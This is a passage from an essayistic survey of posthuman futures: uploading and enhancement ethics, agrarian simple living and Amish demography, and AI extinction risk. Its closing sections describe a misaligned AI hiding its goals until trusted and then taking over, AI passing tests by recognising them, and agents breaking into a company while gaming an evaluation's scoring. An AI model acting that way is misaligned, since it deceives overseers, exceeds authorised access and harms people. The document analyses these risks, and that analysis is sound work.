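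Gradual neuron replacement is the most favourable case. Surgeons replace 1 per cent of Ruth's original neurons each month with artificial ones that do the same job. Throughout, she goes to work, argues with her husband and remembers her childhood. After a little over eight years, none of the original neurons are left. It is hard to name a month in which she died, and the process could meet all of Bostrom's conditions. The philosopher David Chalmers has argued that she would also stay conscious, because otherwise her experience would have to fade while she sincerely reported that nothing had changed.

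Duplication is a harder case. Suppose technicians scan Ruth's brain and run the resulting file on two computers. Both uploads remember her wedding, and each believes she is Ruth. But one can be bored while the other is enjoying herself, so they are two different people. They can't both be Ruth, and choosing one would be arbitrary.

The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted this conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), but denied that it was a disaster. He argued that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has the right connections to Ruth's memories, intentions and character, not that this person is identical to Ruth. If one such successor would be as good as ordinary survival, having two cannot be as bad as death.

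In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider is much more cautious. If the scanner left Ruth's brain unharmed, she would get up from the table and go home, and few people would say that she had moved into the computer. Destroying her brain a minute later would not change who the upload was. Schneider thinks a merger might also kill the person who chose it, even if it happened slowly. If the surgeons in the first case kept every neuron they removed and reassembled them afterwards, there would again be two Ruths, and the one with the original brain would have a strong claim to be the real one, even though the replacement had been gradual.

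No experiment can settle this, because every version of Ruth would sincerely say that she had survived. Parfit's view makes uploading much more attractive, but only if the upload has experiences. The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats the choice as a wager. Someone who destroys her brain to become an upload loses everything if uploads are not conscious, and gains less than she might think if they are, because medicine advanced enough to scan a brain could probably also offer her a long biological life. He may be too hopeful about medicine, but the wager is a good reason for a healthy person to wait. It is a weaker reason for someone who is about to die, because she has much less to lose.

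### Losing human values

Agar also objects to enhancement that leaves the person alive. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that being human leads people to value certain friendships, struggles and pleasures, and that radical enhancement would cut them off from these. A runner who trains for a marathon cares about the effort as well as the time. Legs that covered the distance in ten minutes would improve her time but remove most of what she enjoyed. She might also find it harder to share the experience with friends who had ordinary legs.

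Bostrom's comparison with childhood is the obvious reply to Agar, because a boy who loves toy trains usually grows up to care about other things and is no worse off. But the boy has parents and teachers who know what adulthood is like and can tell him it is worth it. Nobody has been posthuman, so nobody can give that assurance. Agar's objection matters less if people can reverse a change or try it for a month, which would be easier with a drug or an implant than with an upload whose brain no longer exists. Being able to alter desires makes his worry more serious, since someone who edited herself to love her new life would be a poor judge of whether the change had been good.

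A broader group of critics fears for human dignity. *In defense of posthuman dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) calls them bioconservatives and names the bioethicist Leon Kass, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and the environmentalist Bill McKibben among them. Bostrom replies that posthumans could have dignity too. That seems right if dignity depends on how someone thinks and behaves, but it will not persuade critics who think dignity comes from a shared human nature.

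### Designed children

An embryo, unlike an adult, cannot consent to the risks of enhancement. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the philosopher Michael Sandel argues that designing children damages the attitude parents should have towards them, which is to accept a child as a gift whose qualities they did not choose. Parents who choose a child's musical talent may treat the child more like a project. If people start to see ability as a matter of choice, they may also become less willing to help the unlucky.

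In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that a genetically enhanced child may be unable to see herself as the author of her own life, because someone else chose some of her genes before she was born. A girl whose parents push her into violin lessons can rebel and quit, but she has no such way to reject genes they chose for her.

Defenders reply that no child chooses her genes, so leaving them to chance makes her no freer than letting her parents choose. They add that better memory or health would help her whatever she wanted to do. That argument is strong for broadly useful traits but weak for specialised ones, such as a body built for gymnastics. Sandel's objection stands either way, but it applies to controlling parents as well as genetic technology, since he makes the same complaint about parents who organise every hour of a child's life. Neither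 argument has much bearing on an adult who wants an implant.

### Unequal bodies

The most practical objection to enhancement is still Butler's, that it costs money. Rich parents could buy cleverer children, who would earn more and buy still cleverer children of their own, until rich and poor had little in common. Advocates of enhancement usually reply that new technologies start out expensive and get cheaper, as mobile phones did, and that governments could pay for enhancements as they pay for schools and vaccines.

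That reply works better for some enhancements than others. Protection from disease helps a person even if everyone has it, whereas extra height gives no advantage if everyone has it. Getting an enhancement late could also matter more than getting a phone late did. In Hanson's economy, the first few hundred people to upload might fill nearly every job with their copies, so cheaper scans ten years later would be of little use to everyone else.

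If machines do all the paid work, enhancing people's intelligence would no longer raise their wages. But unenhanced people may still die sooner than enhanced people and have less say in how the world is run.

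## Voluntary simplification and the agrarian utopia

Some people would give up longer lives and sharper minds to keep doing work that their neighbours need. An agrarian utopia is an imagined society that makes this choice collectively, with people farming and practising crafts in small communities.

Simplification is chosen, unlike poverty or collapse. A family that hauls water from a well because it can't afford a pump is poor. If the pump factories have closed and nobody can get one, the family is living through a collapse. Frugal people also choose to spend less, but usually to afford something else, as when a couple keeps an old car to pay for a holiday. Simplifiers would refuse a new car even if it were free, because they think they live better without one. They would still have that reason to live simply if machines made nearly everything cheap, even though most of the reason to be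 frugal would be gone.

### Morris, Gandhi and Trainer

In William Morris's *News from Nowhere*, an old man named Hammond tells the narrator how England became "a garden". Morris keeps the population at its Victorian level but spreads it across villages, small towns and large shared houses. Nearly everyone in the countryside, including the scholars, helps on the farms at times. There is no government, because people have had 150 years to get used to treating one another fairly.

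This England is simple but not primitive. New sources of mechanical power helped to break up the factory districts, and anyone who needs coal can still get it. Hammond later explains that machines do the work that would be irksome by hand, while people do by hand whatever they enjoy. Morris objected less to machines than to how their owners used them. In *Signs of Change* (1888), he complained that the people who profited from machines never meant to shorten anyone's working day, only to produce as many saleable goods as possible.

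In an 1884 lecture, *Useful Work versus Useless Toil*, Morris attacked the assumption that all work is useful. He thought work worth doing offers hope of rest, of a product worth having, and of pleasure in the work itself. AI mainly threatens the hope of a product, since a machine could supply the same thing anyway. Morris partly anticipated this when he had Hammond mention a growing fear that people will one day run short of work, which they would miss as a pleasure. Playfair (2014), in *‘Useful work v. useless toil’ by William Morris*, doubts that an economy of craftsmen would give people enough reason to innovate, though that would hardly matter if machines did the inventing.

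The Indian independence leader Mohandas Gandhi, in *Hind Swaraj* (1909), put more weight on self-control than on craft. The book's Editor, who speaks for Gandhi in a dialogue with a sceptical Reader, says that Indians' ancestors knew how to invent machinery but decided to do only what they could with their "hands and feet". He says they kept the same plough for thousands of years and lived in small villages because they saw that the more people get, the more they want. Gandhi contrasted this with a fully mechanised life in which people press one button for their clothes, another for their newspaper and a third for a car.

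He later softened his position. In a 1919 remark collected in *Gandhi on machinery (1919–47)*, he saw room for both textile mills and handlooms. In a conversation printed in *Hind Swaraj or Indian Home Rule*, he made an exception for the Singer sewing machine and said that machines should save the individual's labour, not serve greed. When his questioner pointed out that making sewing machines would require a factory full of power-driven machinery, Gandhi replied that the state should own the factory. State ownership deals with greed, but a village that wants sewing machines still needs steel, and so mines and furnaces somewhere.

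The Australian writer Ted Trainer has argued since the 1980s for what he calls the simpler way. He thinks the average person in a rich country uses perhaps ten times the resources that everyone on Earth could sustainably use. He concludes that people in rich countries should live in small, largely self-sufficient local economies, working for money about two days a week and spending the rest on gardens, crafts, meetings and shared jobs. He would keep hospitals, research and some factories. His main argument is ecological, so it would weaken if advanced machines made clean energy and materials plentiful. He would then have to rely on his other claim, that people would enjoy this life more.

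The three men largely agree about what makes life good, though for different reasons. They think people should spend much of their time on useful effort, do skilled work from start to finish, and live close enough to the people they help to see the results. They also think communities should refuse machines that take these things away. The evidence from Marienthal and the Rohingya camps supports the point about useful effort, but it doesn't show that the work has to be farming or that the community has to be small. A city bus driver also does something people need. He will lose that work once buses drive themselves, but a villager who grows potatoes by hand will be better off than he is only if somebody needs them.

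### Whether anyone needs the potatoes

Three different arrangements go by the name of simple living, and they give different answers.

| Arrangement | Where the advanced machines are | What happens if a villager stops digging |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Nowhere | Her family goes hungry |
| Enclave | Outside the community, which refuses most of them | Her neighbours help, and outsiders could |
| Village supplied by machines | Inside the community but out of sight | Nothing, because machines make up the difference |

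Reversion restores purpose most fully because its stakes are real, including famine. If a farmer doesn't plant in spring, her children will be hungry in February. A critic might say that a civilisation which could rebuild its machines is only playing a very long game, in Suits's sense of accepting obstacles it doesn't need. But no single farmer can call off the game, and after a few generations people may have forgotten how to build the machines.

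In an enclave, a farmer whose crop fails won't starve, because food is for sale a few miles away. But if his neighbours have agreed to raise barns by hand, they still need him, because a barn requires thirty people. Like Ben's need for Ana's wedding speech, their need lasts as long as they want things done that way. The rule doesn't seem arbitrary to the Amish, because they believe God wants them to live apart from the world. Former office workers who formed an enclave because they liked the idea might find the rule harder to take seriously when the work is unpleasant.

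Life Itself's *Future Dissonance* presents a choice between small communities close to nature and a leisured world in which AI does all the work. A village supplied by machines would offer both. Chapman's improved village is roughly like this, keeping the company of village life without the tedium. Prout Village (2024), a plan for model communities, has AI growing and managing the crops while people keep up their manual skills in case of disaster. Practising those skills would be useful, like a lifeboat drill, if the machines could really fail. The rest of the manual work would be exercise or a hobby. If designers hid the machines so well that villagers thought their harvest mattered, the villagers would be mistaken about their own lives, which is what people dislike about Nozick's experience machine.

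### How the Amish choose their machines

The Amish are the best test of an enclave, because they have lived beside an industrial society since industrialisation began. They are Christians whose ancestors began moving to North America from Switzerland and neighbouring countries in the eighteenth century. Their basic unit is the district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households. Each district has its own mostly unwritten rules, called the Ordnung, which baptised members reaffirm twice a year before communion.

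The sociologist Donald Kraybill described in *The Riddle of Amish Culture* (1989) how the large Amish settlement in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, limits technology. Members may ride in a car but not own one, since people with cars would scatter. Several families may share a telephone in a hut by the lane, where it won't interrupt supper. Many farmers use engines at the barn but horses in the fields, which keeps farms small and leaves work for the children. Leaders often let people try a device for a while, then forbid it if they dislike its effects. Other districts reach different decisions, so the Amish have in effect run hundreds of small trials of the same machines.

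The Amish still depend heavily on outsiders. They sell milk, furniture and building work, and need the money for property taxes and hospital bills. When dairies in the 1960s insisted on refrigerated tanks, Lancaster's bishops allowed tanks cooled by diesel engines but refused to let the milk lorries come on Sundays. They are also pacifists who live under the protection of an army in which they don't serve. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from any military draft, from schooling up to the age of sixteen, and from paying or collecting social security.

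Labour obsolescence would strain this arrangement even if nobody meant the Amish any harm. A robot that builds tables for $1 an hour would undercut an Amish carpenter just as it would any other, unless enough buyers wanted tables made by people. Without sales, he would have no cash for taxes or hospitals. A public income could replace the cash, but his church has long refused social security because it thinks members should look after one another. The church might have to either accept the money or give up much of what the money buys.

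### Doubling and the supply of land

About 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, 10,245 more than a year earlier, according to the Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026*. At least 85 per cent of their children join the church as young adults. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff, in *Amish fertility in the United States* (2025), found that Amish women have just over six children on average. They identified probable Amish families in a national survey by their Pennsylvania Dutch speech, farm work and lack of a telephone, and got nearly the same answer from a large database of Amish records.

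With six children per couple, 85 per cent of whom stay Amish, every two parents raise about five Amish adults, so each generation is roughly two and a half times as large as the last. If a generation takes 28 years, the population doubles about every 21 years. Recorded growth is close to this. Amish America's *The Amish Population Has Grown Over 130% Since 2000* (2025) implies a doubling time of 21 years. The Young Center gives 20, but its figures since 2017 imply 22, and growth in the latest year alone implies 28. That last figure may reflect slowing growth or only a low estimate for one year.

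| Amish population | Doublings from 2026 | Year, if each takes 22 years | Year, if each takes 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 842,000 | 1 | 2048 | 2054 |
| 6.7 million | 4 | 2114 | 2138 |
| 54 million | 7 | 2180 | 2222 |
| 431 million | 10 | 2246 | 2306 |

Suppose each person needs ten acres, as when a household of six works sixty acres with horses. The United States has about 880 million acres of farmland, which would support 88 million Amish. If they could buy all of it, they would reach that number around 2196 at the faster rate and 2242 at the slower one. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, put farmland at 9.5 per cent of the Earth's surface, or about 12 billion acres. That is enough for 1.2 billion people living this way, a limit the Amish would reach in about 2280 or 2350. This is only about a seventh of the people alive now, so humanity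 as a whole couldn't adopt Amish farming at ten acres per person.

Land runs short locally much sooner. Lancaster County has roughly 400,000 acres of farmland, enough for 40,000 people at ten acres each, and the Amish settlement centred there is already larger. A participant in the forum discussion *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* notes that farmland there is getting harder to buy and suggests that birth rates could fall as a result. So far many families have moved instead. The Amish founded 43 new settlements in the year to June 2026, and cheaper farmland is one of the usual reasons. Others have stayed and taken up carpentry or construction.

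The demographer Lyman Stone (2018) answered the title question of *How Long Until We're All Amish?* with "Never Gonna Happen". He is surely right that nobody should extend these growth curves for centuries. Growth would stop if only a third of children stayed, or if couples had two or three children instead of six. But the figures rule out the common assumption that a simple way of life must die out once people can see a richer one nearby.

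### Medicine and child deaths

The worst thing about simple living in the past was that so many children died. The psychologists Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson collected historical estimates in 2013 and found that nearly half of all children died before adulthood. At that rate, an Amish mother of six would lose about three children, and the Amish population would take more than sixty years to double.

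Amish communities avoid this largely because there are hospitals nearby. They descend from a few founding families, so some rare inherited diseases are unusually common among them. Since 1989 the Clinic for Special Children in Pennsylvania has diagnosed and treated these diseases, some of which would otherwise cause brain damage in babies within months. Treatment depends on genetic tests and manufactured formula that no Amish district could produce.

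Defenders of simple living can reply that soap, clean water and a knowledge of germs prevent many deaths, and that a village could keep all three without much machinery. But vaccines and antibiotics need laboratories and factories. Trainer would sensibly keep them, so his villages would still depend on industry. Gandhi called hospitals "institutions for propagating sin" because he thought a man who can take a pill for indigestion will overeat again. Even if he was right about overeating, the argument doesn't apply to a baby with measles, who did nothing to cause the illness.

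Refusing medicine would also mean giving up more as medicine improved. If doctors outside an enclave learned to slow ageing, its members would give up decades of life. They might make an exception for medicine, as most Amish do now, but people who lived to 150 and had six children each would run out of land even faster.

### Children who did not choose

Children born into a life of hardship have not chosen it, even if their parents may have. Gandhi's Reader raises a version of this objection when he points out that India's traditional villages also had child widows and twelve-year-old mothers. The Editor answers that these are defects, which people have always tried to remove, and not part of the civilisation he admires. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but it would not protect a girl in a small village where her relatives make the rules and she lives a day's walk from any outsider.

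Amish children can at least leave. They decide about baptism in their late teens or early twenties, and the church does not shun those who leave before baptism. But most finish school at about fourteen, having met few people outside the community. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the United States Supreme Court upheld Amish parents' right to withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children involved, who might have wanted to become pianists or astronauts. The high proportion who stay may like the life, or may not have been prepared for any other, and the figure alone is not enough to tell which.

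In one respect, leaving would be easier in a post-work world. A twenty-year-old with eight years of schooling would not need a job outside, so her lack of qualifications would matter less, provided she could claim the same public income as everyone else. But leaving could be much harder if the most important enhancements had to begin before birth or in early childhood, because she could never fully catch up with people whose parents had chosen them. Habermas worried about parents who choose a child's genes, but parents who refuse to choose also make a decision that she can't undo.

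If all of humanity gave up advanced technology, a person who wanted to leave that way of life would have nowhere to go. Only the first generation would have chosen it. Everyone born afterwards would lack the technology without having chosen to, much as people would after a collapse.

### The pleasures of hard work

Morris came from a wealthy family and wove tapestries because he loved to. Most farmers in history were not free to choose their work that way, and across the world their children have tended to leave for the cities when they could. Farm work is also dangerous. In the United States, about 20 in every 100,000 workers in farming, forestry and fishing die on the job each year, nearly six times the average for all workers.

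Morris answered that poverty had spoiled the countryside. In his story, Hammond says that Victorian labourers never got to eat the food they grew. People who fled to the cities were escaping landlords and hunger as well as farm work, so their departure doesn't prove that they would dislike a well-fed life on their own land. Morris also didn't expect everyone to be good at country work. When townspeople in the story rush back to the villages, they make many blunders, and some have to give up occupations that don't suit them.

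The Amish give him some support, since most of them stay. Yet in the largest settlements most households no longer live mainly by farming. High land prices explain much of this, but the shift also suggests that people stay more for the community and the faith than for the farming. Gandhi advised his educated readers to spend six months in a village the railways had not reached. This is good advice for anyone tempted by the idea, although six months with a planned return is an easier test than forty years of farming.

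### Giving up machines everywhere

Reversion, as in Tegmark's scenario of that name, fails if a single group cheats. The fewer machines everyone else has, the more power a group would gain by secretly building some, so the temptation to cheat would grow as the policy succeeded. Enforcement might be manageable at first, because only a few factories in the world can make the most advanced chips. But governments would have to keep such factories closed for centuries, while the knowledge of how to build them survived in books and memories.

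Somebody would have to do the inspecting, probably with satellites and computers, and would hold more power than the people being inspected. Morris's England has no police and relies on habit. Habit may be enough when a lapse means that one neighbour robs another, but it is much less reassuring when a single lapse could let someone build and control a superintelligence.

Haqq-Misra and his colleagues describe a world that relies on custom for enforcement. They wanted to identify signs of technology that astronomers might detect on other planets, and used possible futures of the Earth as examples. They listed 5,760 combinations of economy, politics, society and technology, discarded those they judged inconsistent, and grouped the rest into ten scenarios set a thousand years from now. The AI model Claude drafted descriptions of the scenarios, which they checked and revised.

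In the scenario "Living with the Land", high technology has passed its peak, and 400 million people live by subsistence farming and crafts. Their settlements grow, shrink and move with the seasons. Rituals and oral traditions teach them that they belong to the living world and discourage them from using technology. This scenario is the only one of the ten futures without radio.

Unlike Morris's garden, this society has scarce resources and is ruled by a few people. Its population fell to about a twentieth of today's through collapse rather than by choice. Because the population is now stable, if women have as many children as the Amish do, about two-thirds of those children must die before becoming parents. Otherwise, couples must limit their families, which a traditional society can do but the Amish do not.

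Other scenarios in the set present simple living more favourably. In "Restoration", which also follows a collapse, four billion people use simple local technologies, have plenty and share power widely. In "Out of Eden", the whole Earth becomes something like an enclave, where opponents of technology live within limits they set themselves while its supporters settle space. In "Deus Ex Machina", conscious AIs leave to build across the solar system, leaving behind devices that keep people on Earth supplied.

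Haqq-Misra and colleagues say that these futures are plausible but make no claim about which is more likely. Some of the gloom comes from their method, because they rejected every combination of scarce resources and widely shared power. This excluded a society of poor equals from the final ten scenarios, although some foraging peoples have lived much like that. A collapse also does not guarantee that people will keep living simply. In "Ouroboros", civilisation repeatedly grows and collapses, and is in its third period of growth at the end of the thousand years.

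## Human extinction and loss of control

Samuel Butler expected machines to treat people well for as long as the machines needed them. Full automation would end that need, which is the main connection between obsolescence and extinction. An AI that killed everyone while people still ran the power stations and chip factories would soon stop working, but it would keep running if robots could do those jobs.

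Human labour could become obsolete without humans going extinct. Most pensioners live for years without anyone needing their labour, because other people have reasons to support them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes experts who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence from experts who expect AI to take over much human work without ending civilisation. Some people who hold the second view expect nearly complete automation, but think humans would still take part in the economy as owners and consumers.

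Humans could also go extinct without becoming obsolete. An engineered virus could kill everyone in a world of full employment, and a faulty AI could destroy the power stations it depended on. Obsolescence removes one reason to keep people alive, but something must still kill them or stop them having children. AI systems might seize control, institutions might stop serving people they no longer need, or comfortable people might have too few children.

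### Takeover by misaligned AI

An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that conflict with what people want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with present methods will be misaligned and will kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares says he means this literally, down to "the last human drawing the last breath", and considers it the most likely outcome.

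In outline, a company trains an AI that is far better than people at research and planning, and the training leaves it with goals that nobody chose. The AI behaves well while people can still switch it off, because resisting would fail. It gains money, computers and eventually robots, until it no longer needs anyone's help. It then kills people because they might build a rival, or they die because it uses the land and energy they need to survive.

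*AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has an ending of this kind. An AI waits until people believe they have made it safe, cures most diseases and ends poverty, and then in mid-2030 kills everyone because they are in the way of its factories. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the passage with disbelief. He notes that one of the forecast's authors, the blogger Scott Alexander, has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity between one in five and one in three. He also points out that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was about six weeks away when he wrote. But that was the most likely year for AI to reach human level, and the forecasters' median dates were later, so an uneventful 2027 would not refute the forecast.

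Pinker's warning that vivid details make a story less probable applies to touches such as the drones that hunt down survivors. The underlying argument doesn't need them. It has four premises:

1. AI systems become more capable than all of humanity together.
2. Their goals diverge from ours.
3. People fail to correct those goals, or to switch the systems off, in time.
4. The systems have no good enough reason to spare us.

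Many critics of the capability premise doubt that intelligence gives anyone so much power over the physical world. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told Scripps News that a design for a lethal virus is a long way from a working virus, because one mistake in assembly can ruin it. Soares replies that an AI might use an automated laboratory. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects more generally that nobody can prove or disprove such predictions. Yudkowsky usually answers that a beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him.

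The chess comparison explains why the story has few details, but chess has fixed rules and players can see the whole board. An AI acting in the world would have to learn many things by experiment, which takes time and equipment. A takeover is therefore much more plausible if people have spent years giving AI systems laboratories, factories and robots, as they probably would while automating their own jobs.

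Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise about goals by arguing that engineers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves as its developers want, but nobody chooses the goals behind the behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet food contained energy, though people later invented sweeteners that contain almost none.

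Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate, because the two evolved together in humans. He also thought that an AI clever enough to run the world would not wreck it by misunderstanding its instructions. The reply is that an AI could be dangerous without either a desire to dominate or a misunderstanding. An AI that only wanted to prove theorems could prove more of them if it had more computers and nobody could switch it off. It might also understand what people wanted without caring whether they got it.

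That answers Pinker, but it shows only that a very capable AI could be dangerous. A harder objection for Yudkowsky and Soares is that current systems learned from human writing and usually do what people mean, so they may have absorbed something close to human values. Yudkowsky and Soares think good behaviour from a weak system reveals little about what a powerful one would do. Researchers surveyed in 2023 were divided on this. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports their views on which of eleven traits at least some leading AI systems would have in 2043. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait that the median researcher thought less likely than not. Yet 54 per cent of researchers said that getting AI to do what people really want was a very important problem or among the most important in the field.

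Pinker would also reject the premise about correction. He argued in 2018 that engineers develop AI like any other technology, testing it before use and constantly adjusting it. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also thought people would react in time, predicting that smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Such disasters seem likely. The median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050.

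Yudkowsky and Soares answer that testing works only on systems too weak to take over. Aircraft designers learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people, but nobody would be left to learn from the first failure of an AI that could defeat humanity. A system might also pass its tests because it recognised them as tests. Warnings help only if people can tell what went wrong. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 20 per cent of researchers thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know an AI's true reasons for its choices. Pinker's answer is much stronger if AI improves gradually than if its capability jumps, because with gradual improvement a system slightly too weak to take over would be a good guide to its successor.

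Someone who accepts all this can still doubt that the AI would kill everyone. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that had spread through the solar system could leave the whole planet to humans and lose almost nothing. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has therefore argued that even a very slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to spare them. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that an AI would not necessarily leave humans the Earth just because it could easily do so. He wrote that the billionaire Bernard Arnault would not give a stranger $77, although that was about the same fraction of his fortune as the Earth's share of the Sun's light.

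Yudkowsky is right about an AI that cares nothing for people. But rich people give small sums to strangers and pay to protect gorillas, and an AI that learned from human writing might pick up a little of that generosity. A more serious difficulty is that sparing people would hold back the AI's growth at first, while all its factories were on Earth. Suppose machines start with the 20 terawatts of power that humanity uses now and double it every year. In just over nine years their waste heat would equal a tenth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by six or seven degrees before any knock-on effects. A few more doublings would make it uninhabitable. The AI could avoid this by building in space or growing more slowly, but it would have to care enough about people to accept the delay.

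If the AI spared people, it would decide how they lived. So a person can reject the premise that the AI would not spare people and still expect humanity to lose control of its future permanently.

Modest differences over the premises also lead to very different conclusions. Someone who gives each premise a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should put the chance of extinction by this route at about 66 per cent. Someone who gives each 50 per cent should put it at about 6 per cent. For a takeover, whether or not anyone survives, the first person's figure would be 73 per cent and the second's 12.5 per cent.

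In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes this as partly what people who fear AI have long worried about. The incident supports the premise about goals, since the agents pursued a target by means that nobody had authorised. It also gives some support to the premise about correction, because OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents only after it was over, according to the company's technical report of August 2026. But OpenAI then contained them. The research organisation METR, which investigated, concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored, a far narrower aim than ruling the world. Breaking into one company does not require abilities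 greater than humanity's, and the incident provides no evidence about whether a superintelligence would spare people.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments mostly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because both economies and governments need people's work. The need for work is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

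Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a customer buying a cup of coffee. She can buy it because farmers, drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because somebody wants her work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI did her job and the barista's, she could buy coffee only with some other income.

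The process would begin with competition, and each step may look sensible to the person who takes it. A firm that lets AI make its decisions can act faster and more cheaply than a rival that waits for human approval, so cautious firms lose customers. Young people stop training for work that AI will soon do, which makes the next round of automation easier. As wages shrink, governments come to rely on taxes from AI companies and have less reason to listen to citizens. The companies can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, so voters find it harder to reverse the change.

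Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but control less and less of what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs amid great wealth. Suppose people's incomes double while the economy grows a hundredfold, and the price of land rises with the economy while the prices of manufactured goods stay the same. A family could then buy twice as many manufactured goods, but only a fiftieth as much land. If AI firms bid up the price of farmland and energy like this, people could eventually starve without anyone deciding to harm them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, and concludes that much of the protection would have to come from making sure people's needs are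 met.

People whose labour is no longer needed could still keep power if the law gives it to them. Pensioners produce little, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and needs its citizens' taxes less than most governments do, but it was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Saudi Arabia's oil money has helped its monarchy avoid sharing power. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive when a government needs its people less, if those institutions exist beforehand. However, both governments still rely on human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and a government with robot police would not have that restraint.

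Another objection is that well-behaved AI systems would warn their owners about what was happening. They might, but a warning does not help a company that would go bankrupt if it slowed down alone. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it is not enough to make each AI do what its designers intend, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Governments could in principle slow every company at once. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI, which a technical stall or a firm international agreement would end.

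The argument is more convincing about lost influence than about extinction. A small tax on a much larger economy could still support everyone, as long as enough land was reserved for food. Extinction would require governments, owners and AI systems all to reject that tax, or to damage the environment so badly that the money no longer helped. This could happen, especially if AI systems came to own most of the wealth, but a long and comfortable dependence looks more likely.

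### Decline through falling births

Humanity could also die out without anyone dying early. In a rich society without jobs, people might fill their lives with travel, games and artificial companions, leaving little room for a partner or a baby. Without immigration, a population will eventually shrink if women have fewer than about 2.1 children each on average. About two-thirds of people already live in countries below that rate. South Korea's was about 0.75 in 2024.

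If women everywhere had an average of 1.5 children, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before. With 30 years to a generation, today's population of 8.3 billion would fall to one million in about 800 years. At South Korea's birth rate, it would take about 260 years. The economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso argue in *After the Spike* (2025) that no automatic mechanism will bring births back up once the world's population starts to fall.

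Despite low average birth rates, however, some groups still have large families, such as the Amish, and they would make up a growing share of a shrinking population. Low birth rates alone would end humanity only if every such group also began having too few children to replace itself, and continued to do so for centuries. Machines might also make parenthood easier by taking over the laundry and the night feeds.

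Longer lives would further reduce the risk from falling births. If the yearly risk of death stayed at one in a thousand, 8.3 billion people would need only 8.3 million births a year to keep their numbers steady, about a sixteenth of the present figure. Falling births are therefore unlikely to cause extinction while people can still change course, but they would be much more dangerous after disempowerment. In Tegmark's benevolent dictator scenario, the AI limits how many children people may have. An AI that set the limit at one could end the species gently within a thousand years.

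### What experts estimate

Most surveys ask about extinction and disempowerment together. In their 2023 survey of AI authors, Grace and colleagues put three versions of the question to different, randomly chosen groups of researchers. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the newest survey in the series, collected answers in December 2024, but AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question had risen from 5 to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

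In May and June 2026, experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Respondents | Outcome | Median (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 |
| 655 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5 |
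| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 10 |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progresses slowly | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2 |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progresses rapidly | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10 |

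Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is one of those routes. Yet in 2023 the researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10 per cent, while those asked about AI in general gave 5 per cent. Mentioning a specific danger probably made it easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues reasonably point out that the two medians are still fairly close. They also cite a much larger effect in a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how they were asked. Graduates who first saw the odds of some very unlikely events gave much lower numbers.

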